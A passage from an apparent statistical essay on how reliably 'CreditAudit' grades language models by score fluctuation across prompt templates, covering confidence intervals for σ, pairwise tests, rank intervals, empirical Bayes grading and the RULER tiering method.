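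New York City made its school grades partly relative in 2010 by limiting how many schools could receive an A or a B, and over 71% of elementary schools dropped to a lower grade. Jacobsen and colleagues found that parents became less satisfied, although test results were mixed and had improved at some schools. Higher grades brought no matching rise in satisfaction, according to Michigan State University (2013).

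None of these studies involved people choosing AI models, and a company's engineers may read a table more carefully than a parent or a diner. But the British labels suggest that printing σ beside the letter won't be enough.

Showing categories alongside the numbers may help. *Bringing meaning to numbers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments on health decisions. People made more use of numbers about quality of care when the graphs also had boundary lines and labels such as "good" and "poor". In that format, the categories helped people interpret a position on a scale they could still see.

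Adding more figures doesn't solve the problem either. Jacobsen and colleagues sat in on training sessions for parents in Kentucky whose school reports gave a letter, a rank, a percentile and a raw score. One parent complained that the four could support all kinds of interpretations.

An evaluator could instead plot every model on a single line by its fluctuation, mark the cut-offs and write each letter above its section. Buyers would see that the two Llama models nearly touch and that AAA has a wide gap in the middle. A second line could show each model's mean score along with its worst, so buyers choosing Qwen3-32B over GLM-4.5 would see how much accuracy they were giving up.

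## How certain a model's grade is

CreditAudit calculates each model's σ from ten templates, and another ten would have produced a different σ. If we split the published scores into templates 00 to 04 and 05 to 09, calculate σ from each half and apply the quartile rule to each, six of the 13 models get the same grade both times. Grades assigned at random would match for about three. Kimi-K2 gets BBB on the first half, with a σ of 2.04, and AAA on the second, with a σ of 1.04. Five templates give a rougher estimate than ten, so the published grades should be somewhat more repeatable than this.

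### What ten templates reveal about σ

A developer could word a system prompt in countless ways. Suppose CreditAudit's ten templates are a random sample of them, and call the standard deviation over all possible prompts σ_true. The published σ is an estimate of σ_true. If a model's scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the quantity

(n − 1) × σ² / σ_true²

follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of templates. With ten templates there are nine degrees of freedom, and the quantity falls between 2.70 and 19.02 in 95% of samples. Solving for σ_true gives a 95% confidence interval:

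σ × √(9/19.02) ≤ σ_true ≤ σ × √(9/2.70)

The 95% confidence interval for the true value therefore runs from about 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate, meaning that 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the sampling distribution of a variance is not symmetric, as *Confidence interval for a normal variance* explains.

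The table applies this to the published scores. The last column lists every grade the interval overlaps, with the cut-offs fixed at 1.30, 1.57 and 2.04.

| Model | Grade | σ | 95% interval for σ_true | Grades within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | AAA | 0.63 | 0.43 to 1.15 | AAA |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AAA | 0.72 | 0.50 to 1.32 | AAA, AA |
| Seed-1.6 | AAA | 1.24 | 0.85 to 2.26 | all four |
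| Qwen3-32B | AAA | 1.30 | 0.89 to 2.37 | all four |
| Qwen3-235B | AA | 1.43 | 0.98 to 2.60 | all four |
| GLM-4.5 | AA | 1.51 | 1.04 to 2.75 | all four |
| Kimi-K2 | AA | 1.57 | 1.08 to 2.88 | all four |
| DeepSeek V3 | A | 1.79 | 1.23 to 3.26 | all four |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | A | 1.81 | 1.25 to 3.31 | all four |
| Llama 3.3 70B | A | 2.04 | 1.41 to 3.73 | AA, A, BBB |
| Llama 3 8B | BBB | 2.09 | 1.43 to 3.81 | AA, A, BBB |
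| GLM-4.5-Air | BBB | 2.25 | 1.55 to 4.11 | AA, A, BBB |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | BBB | 2.63 | 1.81 to 4.81 | A, BBB |

Seven of the 13 models could belong in any grade, and only Seed-1.6-Flash stays within a single grade. For the rest, the letter rules out little. We can be fairly confident that Flash-Lite doesn't deserve AAA or AA, but we can't be as confident that GLM-4.5 is steadier than the average model in the pool.

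Ten templates give a much more precise estimate of a model's mean score than of its σ. Kimi-K2's mean of 63.97 has a standard error of 0.50 points (1.57 divided by the square root of 10), while means across the pool range from 30 to 82. The typical error in σ is nearly a quarter of σ. An audit can therefore rank models by accuracy quite well even when it has too few templates to rank them by steadiness.

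### Comparing two models

To test whether two models differ in steadiness, we can divide the larger variance by the smaller (an F-test). With ten templates per model, the ratio must exceed about 4.0 to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally steady models would produce such a ratio in only 5% of audits.

Qwen3-32B has an AAA and Llama 3 8B a BBB, with fluctuations of 1.30 and 2.09. The ratio of their variances is 2.6, well short of the 4.0 needed for the test to separate them. Two equally steady models would show a ratio of at least 2.6 in about 17% of audits. The test does separate Qwen3-32B from Seed-1.6-Flash, with a ratio of 4.2, although both have an AAA.

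Of all 78 pairs, 20 pass the test, and 18 of those involve Seed-1.6-Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other 11 models form 55 pairs, of which only two pass. About three would pass by chance if all 11 were equally steady. Their published fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.43 points, the same spread that ten-template estimates would show if each model had a true σ of 1.83, the group's average. Under Bartlett's test, which compares many variances at once, differences as large as those among the 11 models would arise by chance 45% of the time, compared with 0.5% for all 13.

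The 11 models may still differ in steadiness. Setting aside the two lowest values after seeing the results makes the rest look more alike, and a test with only ten templates could easily miss a real difference of 20 or 30%. But Song and colleagues spread these 11 models over all four grades, even though the order in their data could be luck.

### When the assumptions fail

Both calculations assume normal scores. Minitab's *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test* warns that the chi-square method is "extremely sensitive" to this assumption and can be badly wrong with skewed or heavy-tailed data. A heavy-tailed model is one that usually scores about the same but occasionally collapses. The variance of the estimate σ² is

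σ_true⁴ × [2/(n − 1) + κ/n]

where κ, the excess kurtosis, is zero for a normal distribution and positive for heavy tails. With κ = 3 and ten templates, the typical error in the variance is about 1.5 times what the chi-square method assumes. Adding templates shrinks the error but doesn't repair the method, because the two terms in the brackets shrink together and the interval stays too narrow.

Some models' scores may well have heavy tails. Template 07 alone accounts for half of GLM-4.5-Air's total squared distance from its mean score. Ten scores are too few to tell whether that result was bad luck or whether the model's score would also collapse on other, untested prompts.

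The templates must also be independent of one another. Two templates designed to elicit short answers may affect a model in much the same way, in which case the second adds little information. If the ten were five pairs of near-duplicates, there would be only four degrees of freedom, and σ_true would lie between 0.60 and 2.87 times the estimate. A more basic problem is that Song and colleagues chose the ten styles deliberately rather than at random, so it is unclear what wider set of prompts they represent. A company that will only ever use these ten templates can ignore this source of uncertainty and consider only the noise floor, which is the variation between repeated runs of one template.

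The F-test also requires two independent samples (Weisstein, *F-Test*), but all of CreditAudit's models answered the same questions under the same templates. The Pitman–Morgan test works for paired scores like these. It checks whether the sum of two models' scores is correlated with their difference. The covariance equals one model's variance minus the other's, so it is zero when the two are equally steady. For Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 8B, this test gives a probability of 18%, almost the same as the F-test's.

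### How many templates would be enough

We can estimate how many templates would separate two grades by taking a typical model from each, with the average σ for its grade (0.97, 1.50, 1.88 and 2.32, from AAA to BBB). To have an 80% chance of a significant F-test, an evaluator needs about

n = 1 + 7.85 / (ln r)²

templates, where r is the ratio of the two true fluctuations. The formula gives roughly 40 templates for AAA against AA, 160 for AA against A, and 180 for A against BBB. An audit of 13 models with 180 templates and 300 questions would take about 700,000 answers, 18 times as many as CreditAudit collected.

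Even that would separate only typical models. Telling apart the two Llama models, at 2.04 and 2.09, would take about 19,000 templates, which is more than any sensible budget allows.

A smaller increase would still help, because most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen templates. With 30 templates, the 95% interval runs from 0.80 to 1.34 times the estimate, and with 100 it runs from 0.88 to 1.16 times.

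### A probability for each grade

The intervals above understate how uncertain the grades are, because they treat the cut-offs as exact. Each cut-off is a single model's σ, so it is as uncertain as that σ. For example, the AAA cut-off is Qwen3-32B's σ of 1.30, which has an interval from 0.89 to 2.37.

The bootstrap allows for errors in both the fluctuations and the cut-offs by imitating a repeat of the whole audit. The evaluator would

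1. draw ten templates at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for every model;
2. draw 100 questions from each test in the same way, again using the same draw for every model and template;
3. recalculate all 13 fluctuations, the three cut-offs and the grades;
4. repeat this several thousand times and count how often each model gets each grade.

The shared draws preserve what the models have in common, such as a template that is hard for all of them. A report could then give Kimi-K2 a probability for each of the four grades instead of only an AA.

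The second step requires a record of which questions each model got right, but CreditAudit's tables give only total scores. Those scores are enough for a simpler check, in which we leave out one template at a time and grade the models again. The table shows how many times each model received each grade in the ten reruns.

| Model | Published grade | AAA | AA | A | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | AAA | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
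| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AAA | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 | AAA | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AAA | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | AA | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | AA | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | AA | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | A | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | BBB | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | BBB | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
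| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | BBB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Eight of the ten reruns change at least two grades, and the one without template 05 changes six. Llama 3.3 70B gets BBB more often than its published A. Each rerun keeps nine of the ten templates, so these counts make the grades look more certain than they are, and they are not probabilities. A bootstrap draw contains only about 6.5 different templates on average, so its results vary more.

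Resampling questions matters because a prompt's effect depends on which questions the evaluator asks. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts by accuracy for each of three small models on two tests, using five random sets of questions. With 100 questions per set, the average rank correlation between two sets ranged from 0.46 to 0.89, depending on the model and test. Two to four different prompts came first across the five sets. Part of σ at this sample size must therefore come from the choice of questions.

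The bootstrap has two side effects that an evaluator should correct. Repeated templates make the bootstrapped fluctuations about 5% too small on average. This doesn't affect relative grades, because it applies to all models alike, but it would matter with fixed cut-offs. Repeated questions affect some models more than others. A random slip on a question that appears twice counts double, which roughly doubles the noise floor's contribution to the variance, so models with a lot of such noise would look worse than they should.

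Ties are a more serious problem. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports simulations in which bootstrap intervals contained a model's true rank 98% of the time when all the models differed, but only 66% of the time when some were tied. (For tied models, an interval had to contain every rank they shared.) The bootstrap starts from the measured gap between two models, so if one of two equal models was lucky in the original audit, it also comes out ahead in most of the redraws. Since 11 of CreditAudit's models could be nearly tied, bootstrap probabilities would probably overstate the certainty of their grades.

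### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

A rank interval is the range of ranks a model could hold, given the uncertainty of the measurements. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build it by testing each model against every other and counting the results that are significant. In a pool of M models, with rank 1 the best,

best possible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better

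worst possible rank = M − number of models significantly worse

When a pairwise test can't tell which of two models ranks higher, the rank intervals allow either order, so ties widen the intervals instead of invalidating them. In the same simulations where the bootstrap's coverage fell to 66%, these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time.

When many tests are run, some will be significant by luck, so Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction to guard against this. For a 95% interval in a pool of 13, each end of the interval has a 2.5% error allowance and 12 tests. The smallest of the 12 p-values must be below 2.5%/12, the next below 2.5%/11, and so on, until one misses its threshold and the procedure stops.

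Applying this procedure to CreditAudit's fluctuations, with F-tests for the comparisons, requires a variance ratio of about 8.3 for significance at the first step. Six models are significantly less steady than Seed-1.6-Flash, so its rank lies between 1 and 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank lies between 1 and 9, Llama 3.3 70B's between 2 and 13, and those of Llama 3 8B, GLM-4.5-Air and Flash-Lite between 3 and 13. For the remaining seven models, the interval is 1 to 13, so the audit doesn't narrow down their rank at all.

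These intervals are marginal, meaning each has a 95% chance of being right on its own. A buyer who picks the model that seems best from the whole list needs simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% chance of all being right together. Simultaneous intervals treat all 156 one-sided tests as one family and are usually wider.

An evaluator can also set a margin below which differences don't matter. Neuhof and Benjamini tried a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy on 15 models. Models that had each held a single rank then had overlapping rank intervals, because many of the statistically significant differences were too small to matter in practice.

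### Questions, subjects or prompts

Every test of this kind needs a unit, the thing that would change if someone repeated the study. Neuhof and Benjamini show how much the choice of unit matters, using results for 15 models on the knowledge test MMLU. Each model had answered questions in 57 subjects under 100 versions of the prompt, and the researchers sampled 100 questions per subject.

With all 570,000 answers per model treated as separate units, the models' ranks were clear. But the answers are not independent, since the same question appears 100 times, and the result holds only for this exact set of questions and prompts. With the 100 prompts as units, the ranks were about as clear. With the 57 subjects as units, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. The intervals overlapped because the models' relative accuracy varied more from subject to subject than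 from prompt to prompt. The smaller number of units doesn't explain the overlap, since a random selection of 57 prompts still gave clear ranks.

Two models in CreditAudit show the same effect on a smaller scale. GLM-4.5 averages 2.8 points more than Kimi-K2. With templates as units, the 95% interval for the difference is 1.0 to 4.7 points, so GLM-4.5 would very likely still score higher under new prompts on the same 300 questions. If the two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, the interval with questions as units would be roughly −2 to 8 points, and Kimi-K2 could easily score higher on new questions.

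The right unit to resample depends on what will change for the buyer. A company that keeps rewriting its prompt for one fixed task should resample prompts. A company that will use the model for new kinds of work needs to know how rankings vary between subjects. CreditAudit's grades concern changes of prompt, so prompt templates are the natural unit, but a buyer who will ask different questions should resample the questions too.

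*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* also predicts a model's rank on a task that nobody has tested yet. Neuhof and Benjamini build a rank interval for the model on each existing task, then take a low quantile of the lower ends and a high quantile of the upper ends. From 47 MMLU subjects, for instance, they took the 12th-lowest lower end and the 36th-lowest upper end. The resulting range should contain the model's rank on a new subject at least 45% of the time, and it met that rate for all 15 models on ten held-out subjects.

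With only three tasks, as in CreditAudit, the method can't guarantee more than 45% coverage if each task's interval has the usual 95%. A 90% guarantee would require at least 39 tasks. The method also assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones, which is hard to defend for a buyer whose work is nothing like a multiple-choice exam.

### Rankings that change with the prompt

Models may rank differently on different kinds of prompt, and buyers often know something about the prompts they will use. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) analysed about 140,000 human votes between pairs of answers. It let each model's estimated quality vary with ten features of the prompt, such as whether it involved code or creativity, and calculated rank intervals for ten models on each feature.

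Only two of the 100 intervals narrow to a single rank. Grok-4 comes first for highly specific prompts, and Amazon's Nova Pro comes last for creative ones. Most of the other intervals span at least half the table. Still, some differences between types of work are clear. Grok-4 ranks last for a typical mix of features in complex coding tasks and first for a creative mix, with no uncertainty about either rank. An overall grade would average these two results and not describe Grok-4's performance on either type of work.

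In a second data set with five older models, the ranking became less certain as prompts got longer. For prompts of up to 240 tokens (word fragments), one version of GPT-4 was clearly first. Beyond 1,127 tokens, any of the five could have held any rank. Avelar Menendez and colleagues assume that quality changes linearly with prompt length, so the wide intervals are partly due to how far they had to extend that line. They suggest that when the ranking is this uncertain, buyers might be better off choosing by cost or speed.

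Changing the prompt also changes model rankings in ordinary office work. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models on summarising 850 EU legal documents under three prompts, from a generic instruction to a detailed one that specified four sections. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Yet some models moved by up to seven places in the ranking.

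The two findings are consistent because scores in the middle of the ranking are close together. If the fifteen models were spread evenly over 0.242, they would be 0.017 apart, and a change of 0.034 would move a model about two places. The actual gaps in the middle were even smaller. The strongest and weakest groups remained separate under all three prompts. The average rank correlation between prompts (Kendall's τ) was 0.68, which means that on average about 17 of the 105 pairs of models changed order from one prompt to another.

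The 14% figure also depends on which models are in the pool. The same calculation for CreditAudit gives 10% with all 13 models but 16% without Llama 3 8B, whose very low scores stretch the range. Adding one poor model can make the percentage small, so a small percentage is weak evidence that prompts don't matter.

Dalerci and colleagues conclude that their rankings are better read as broad tiers than as exact positions. For all 39 models in the full benchmark, they bootstrapped the test items within each data set and counted how many models had intervals overlapping the leader's. The top tier had one model in summarisation, seven in topic extraction and 16 in question answering.

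These tiers depend on the method. When Dalerci and colleagues weighted each data set by its size instead of equally, the top tier in question answering shrank from 16 models to four. Requiring intervals not to overlap is also a strict criterion, since two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test would find a significant difference. Because all the models worked on the same documents, paired tests would probably have separated more models. However, the intervals leave out the effect of rewording the prompt, which in the summarisation experiment was larger than the typical width of an interval.

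## Assigning grades with a known error rate

An evaluator who divides a pool at its quartiles fixes the number of grades before seeing any data. CreditAudit has four grades, although ten templates are too few to determine the right grade for most of its 13 models. Two newer methods determine the number of grades from the data and give models the same grade unless the evidence separates them. One comes from a study of discrimination by employers, the other from a study of AI leaderboards.

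### A bet on every pair

Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded large US companies on how they treat Black job applicants. They based the grades on an experiment in which they had sent about 84,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies, with distinctively Black or white names assigned at random, and recorded which applicants each company contacted within 30 days. They left out 11 companies that had contacted too few applicants or advertised too few jobs, leaving 97.

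The typical company contacted white applicants about 10% more often than Black applicants, but the standard error of a company's result was also about 10%. Twenty-one companies appeared to favour Black applicants, which could easily be chance. A simple ranking of the 97 results would therefore have depended heavily on chance.

Kline and colleagues dealt with the noise in two steps, a method known as empirical Bayes. They first estimated how the true gaps vary between companies. Measured gaps vary more than true ones, roughly according to

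variance of measured values = variance of true values + average squared standard error

so knowing the standard errors lets an analyst work backwards to the spread of the true values. (Kline and colleagues estimated the whole shape of the distribution, not just its variance.) They then combined this distribution with each company's own result to get a posterior, which gives the probability of each possible true value for that company. An imprecise result counts for less than a precise one. AutoNation had the largest measured gap, for example, but Genuine Parts, with only the sixth-largest, ranked as the worse discriminator because its result was more precise.

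The posteriors give a probability π, for any two companies, that the one that looks worse really is worse. Grading then becomes a series of bets. Putting a pair in the right order earns λ points, a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. Putting it in the wrong order costs 1 point, and giving both companies the same grade earns nothing. The expected gain from ranking a single pair is

λπ − (1 − π)

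which is positive only if π is greater than 1/(1 + λ). Kline and colleagues chose λ = 0.25, so a mistake costs four times what a correct ordering earns, and a pair has to be at least 80% certain to be worth ranking. With λ = 1, anything above 50% is enough and nearly every company gets its own grade. With λ = 0, they all share one.

The data don't determine λ. Kline and colleagues suggest choosing it based on what readers already know. Suppose a share q of readers already know which of two companies is better, the rest would guess if the grades were equal, and everyone follows the grades when they differ. The best choice is then λ = (1 − q)/(1 + q), so 0.25 suits an audience in which 60% already know the answer. By the same reasoning, an evaluator whose readers know nothing about AI models should set λ close to 1 and accept far more mistakes, because even an unreliable ranking is better than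 guessing. An evaluator who worries about harming a model's developer with a wrong grade would want a lower λ.

### How the employers' grades turned out

With λ at 0.25, the method produced three grades. When Kline and colleagues repeated the analysis accounting for each company's industry, they got four. The table includes error rates among companies with different grades, calculated from the published figures.

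| | Without industry | With industry |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in each grade, worst to best | 2, 81, 14 | 9, 17, 60, 11 |
| Misranking rate, all pairs | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Misranking rate, pairs with different grades | 14% | 10% |
| Variation between companies explained | about 25% | 70% |

Companies with the worst of the three grades had an average gap of 24%, compared with 3% for those with the best.

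The misranking rate is the share of all pairs of companies that the grades put in the wrong order. BFI's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a summary from the University of Chicago, reports a rate of less than 4%. That figure includes the 72% of pairs that share a grade and so can't be in the wrong order. Among the other 28%, about one pair in seven is in the wrong order. An evaluator could reach a misranking rate of zero by giving every company the same grade, so it should publish both the rate for all pairs and the rate for pairs with different grades. Adding industry to the method raised the first rate but lowered the second, because the method ranked twice as many pairs and ranked them more accurately.

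Using industry to assign grades can hurt individual companies. Disney's result slightly favoured Black applicants but was very imprecise, so without industry Disney got the middle of the three grades. Most of the Disney jobs in the experiment were in shops, and retailers of its type had large gaps on average, so including industry lowered Disney to the worst grade. An AI evaluator could group models by developer in the same way. This would probably make the grades more accurate on average, but it would be unfair to a steady model from a developer whose other models are unsteady. The choice of groups also matters. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) used different industry groups in an earlier draft, and the grades explained 47% of the variation, not 70%.

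Kline and colleagues also tried grouping companies into quartiles by their posterior averages. This produced fewer mistakes than ranking every company separately, but it lost too much information to be worthwhile.

They also tested the method on a smaller problem with a known answer. They graded the 76 first names in the experiment by how often employers contacted applicants with each name, without using the race associated with the name. The method produced two grades. In the higher grade, 35 of the 53 names were distinctively white, compared with 3 of the 23 in the lower grade.

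### Grading four models, then thirteen

The same method works on CreditAudit's fluctuations if they are put on a logarithmic scale. The error in σ grows with σ, but the error in its logarithm is about 0.25 for every model tested on ten templates. The logarithms of the 13 published values have a variance of 0.175. Subtracting the noise variance, which is 0.25² or about 0.062, leaves 0.113, or about 65% of the total, for real differences between models. The best guess for the logarithm of each model's σ therefore lies 65% of the way from the pool's average to the model's own result. Seed-1.6-Flash, with a published σ of 0.63, would have an estimated true value of about 0.9.

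If the true values follow a normal distribution on this scale, the probability that the model with the higher published σ really is less steady is

π = Φ(2.28 × ln(higher σ / lower σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. For π to reach 80%, one σ must be about 1.45 times the other. The table applies the formula to four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.72), Seed-1.6 (1.24), Kimi-K2 (1.57) and Llama 3.3 70B (2.04).

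| Pair, steadier model first | π | Expected gain from ranking, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Seed-1.6 | 89.2% | +0.115 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 | 96.2% | +0.203 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B | 99.1% | +0.239 |
| Seed-1.6, Kimi-K2 | 70.5% | −0.119 |
| Kimi-K2, Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | −0.094 |
| Seed-1.6, Llama 3.3 70B | 87.2% | +0.089 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly deserves a grade of its own. The other three models are harder to grade because no set of grades can match the best choice for every pair. Seed-1.6 should tie with Kimi-K2, and Kimi-K2 with Llama 3.3 70B, but Seed-1.6 should rank above Llama 3.3 70B. The method therefore adds up the gains for each possible set of grades and picks the set with the highest total.

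| Grades, steadiest first | Total expected gain |
|---|---|
| Gemini; the other three together | 0.557 |
| Gemini; Seed-1.6 and Kimi-K2; Llama | 0.552 |
| Gemini; Seed-1.6; Kimi-K2 and Llama | 0.527 |
| Four separate grades | 0.433 |

Two grades come out best, but only narrowly. CreditAudit rated these four models AAA, AAA, AA and A, whereas the method gives one of the AAA models its own grade and puts the other three models together in the other grade.

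The method sorts the whole pool into three grades. Seed-1.6-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro get the top grade, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gets the bottom one, and the other ten models get the middle one. Under the same assumptions, the expected misranking rate is 3%, compared with 14% for CreditAudit's quartile grades. Among pairs with different grades, the rates are 7% and 18%. The quartile grades put about 22 more pairs in the right order and about 9 more in the wrong order, so they do worse overall if a wrong ordering counts four times as much as a right one.

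These rates are accurate only if the distribution of true values is estimated well, and 13 models are too few for that. If the evaluator removes the two steadiest models, the logarithms of the other 11 have a variance of 0.057, which is less than noise alone should produce. The estimated variance of the true values is then zero, and all 11 models get the same grade. Flash-Lite therefore has a grade of its own only because two much steadier models are in the pool. Even when the grades are derived from the data, they still depend on which models the evaluator tests.

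### Tiers from resampled tasks

In *SOTA or Luck*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) group models without estimating a distribution of true values. They use a method called RULER to examine how a leaderboard might have looked with different tasks. They tried it on a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems try to fix 500 real software problems. The snapshot had 173 entries, each a model combined with the software that runs it.

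RULER makes 5,000 random draws of 268 tasks from the 500, allowing repeats within a draw, and ranks all the entries on each draw. The rank probability matrix records the share of draws in which each entry takes each rank. Two entries tied for first place on the real leaderboard with 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time and overstate how certain the order of near-equal models is. Smaller draws are noisier, so near-equal models change places more often. But draws that are too small hide real differences. Xu and colleagues simulated two models whose true scores were 10 points apart on 500 tasks. The better model came first 97% of the time with draws of 268 tasks, but only 81% with draws of 41.

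The next step turns each row of the matrix into a rank interval by cutting off up to 10% of the probability at each end. (Rank intervals can also come from tests between pairs of models, as Neuhof and Benjamini's do.) RULER then goes down the leaderboard and adds entries to a tier as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. The first seven intervals on SWE-bench Verified are 1–6, 1–6, 1–7, 2–13, 3–15, 3–15 and 3–16, which share ranks 3 to 6. The two entries tied for ninth place have intervals of 5–21, so they can join, but this leaves only ranks 5 and 6 in common. The leading tier closes after 13 entries, all of which could plausibly be sixth. The leaderboard has 15 tiers in total.

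Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 benchmarks and found that more than one model shared the top tier on 12 of them. LiveBench's instruction-following test has only 50 tasks, and 19 of the 81 models share its top tier. When they combined those tasks with LiveBench's coding and language tasks, making 318 in total, only one model was in the top tier.

Models in the same tier may still differ in performance. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified includes systems that scored 79.2% and 76.8%, a difference of 12 solved problems, and the higher-scoring system may well be better. Xu and colleagues assume exact ties in their proofs, but they present the tiers as groups of models whose order can't be determined from the data. A boundary between tiers doesn't guarantee a real difference either, because the last model in one tier and the first in the next can have almost identical scores and rank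 intervals that overlap almost completely.

The size of a tier also depends on how cautious the evaluator is. With intervals that cover 99% of the probability instead of 80%, the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 entries to 29. A place in the top tier is therefore easiest to get on a short test with a cautious evaluator, and developers would have good reason to advertise that place. RULER doesn't calculate a misranking rate. The 80% applies to each model's own rank, so a buyer still can't tell how often two models in different tiers are in the wrong order.

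However, RULER does correct the scores for luck. The model at the top of a leaderboard is usually one that did better than it would on other tasks, an effect known as the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimate that this effect adds 0.9 points to the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, so the corrected score is 78.3% rather than 79.2%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. To check the correction, they repeatedly chose a winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. On average across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after.

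An evaluator can't apply RULER directly to CreditAudit's grades, because it ranks average scores, not fluctuations, and needs each model's result on every question.

### Other reasons for coarse grades

Economists have proposed several reasons besides noise to use a few broad grades. These reasons could apply even if evaluators measured perfectly, but each depends on an assumption about the people involved.

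In *Grading exams*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) assume that students care mainly about their class rank. They find that broad grades such as A, B and C often make such students work harder than exact marks do. For example, a student who could beat the class without studying has nothing to gain from studying if the teacher publishes exact marks. If the teacher publishes only letters, the same student may have to study to avoid sharing a B with weaker classmates.

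AI developers plausibly care about rank too, so quantile grades may meet this assumption. But Dubey and Geanakoplos also find that fixed boundaries motivate students better than grading on a curve when students' scores are independent. Scores in CreditAudit are not independent, because the models share templates, so this result neither supports CreditAudit's curve nor shows that it is worse than fixed boundaries.

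In *Information reliability and welfare*, Goel and Thakor (2015) model credit ratings as coarse because the rating agency cares about both borrowers and investors. The agency would like to exaggerate a borrower's quality somewhat, but would rather be honest than exaggerate too much. Investors know this, so they wouldn't believe very precise ratings. With only a few broad grades, any exaggeration means moving a borrower up a whole grade, which is more than the agency wants. Coarse grades therefore result from investors' distrust, and they can leave society worse off than precise ones would. However, Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor (2024), in *Can information imprecision be valuable*, find that coarse ratings can be best for society even when precision costs nothing.

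Goel and Thakor's argument requires a rater who can distort the grade without anyone being able to check. CreditAudit doesn't meet this condition because its scores and formula are public. An evaluator who keeps the scores secret, or who chooses the templates after seeing how the models perform, comes closer to meeting it.

The third argument is about participation. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, consider a certifier who wants to inform the public as well as possible but can only test companies that apply, at some cost to themselves. In their simplest example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If applying costs 0.4 on the same scale and the certifier publishes exact scores, a company applies only if its score would be at least 0.4 above the average quality of the companies that don't apply. Only companies above 0.8 apply, and the public learns little about the rest.

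If the certifier instead publishes only a pass for anyone above 0.5, a company at 0.55 gains from being grouped with much better ones. Companies that pass average 0.75 in quality, and the others average 0.25. The difference of 0.5 is worth the cost, so the whole top half applies. The public's average squared error in judging quality falls from 0.043 to 0.021. A pass mark of 0.4, with exact scores only for companies above 0.8, lowers the error to 0.011. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that one of these two designs is always best when the public has the same expectations of every company. Several letter grades can be better if the public already expects more of some companies than of others.

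This argument doesn't apply to quantile grades for public AI models, because an evaluator can test those models without the developer's permission. Harbaugh and Rasmusen expect more detailed grades in that case, and the environmental labels they examined fit that pattern. Only five of the 174 voluntary labels had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. The argument would apply to unreleased models, which an evaluator can test only if the developer agrees. Even then, a developer deciding whether to seek a grade would need to know the pass mark, and the evaluator can't set a quantile cut-off until it has tested the whole pool.

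None of these arguments justifies four groups of equal size. The best argument for coarse grades in CreditAudit is still that the measurements are noisy, but quartile cut-offs don't account for that noise.

### What an evaluator needs, and what stays broken

Empirical Bayes grading needs a standard error for every model and enough models to estimate how their true values vary. In simulations based on their 97 employers, Kline and colleagues found that the estimated error rates were only slightly too optimistic, but they warn that the bias grows when the distribution is poorly estimated. With a dozen models, an evaluator could use the distribution from earlier audits, if those used similar tests and templates. The basic method also assumes that errors are independent between models, which isn't true when the models share templates and questions. RULER avoids that assumption by drawing the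 same tasks for every model, but it needs the full record of results. It also treats each model's answers as fixed, so its intervals leave out the variation between repeated runs.

Both methods only rank models. Kline and colleagues point out that their procedure doesn't guarantee that a company with the worst grade discriminates heavily, or that one with the best grade doesn't discriminate at all. They therefore print each company's estimated gap and its uncertainty beside the grade.

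Neither method can correct a badly chosen measure. Flash-Lite's collapse on MMLU-Pro and Seed-1.6-Flash's cancelling swings still affect their grades. The 3% misranking rate is the chance of ranking two models in the wrong order by σ, and it would be just as low if σ were unrelated to how the models behave in use.

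## Checking grades against outcomes, as credit rating does

Credit rating agencies can test whether their grades predict anything, because a borrower either defaults or doesn't. Every year they publish the share of borrowers in each grade that defaulted.

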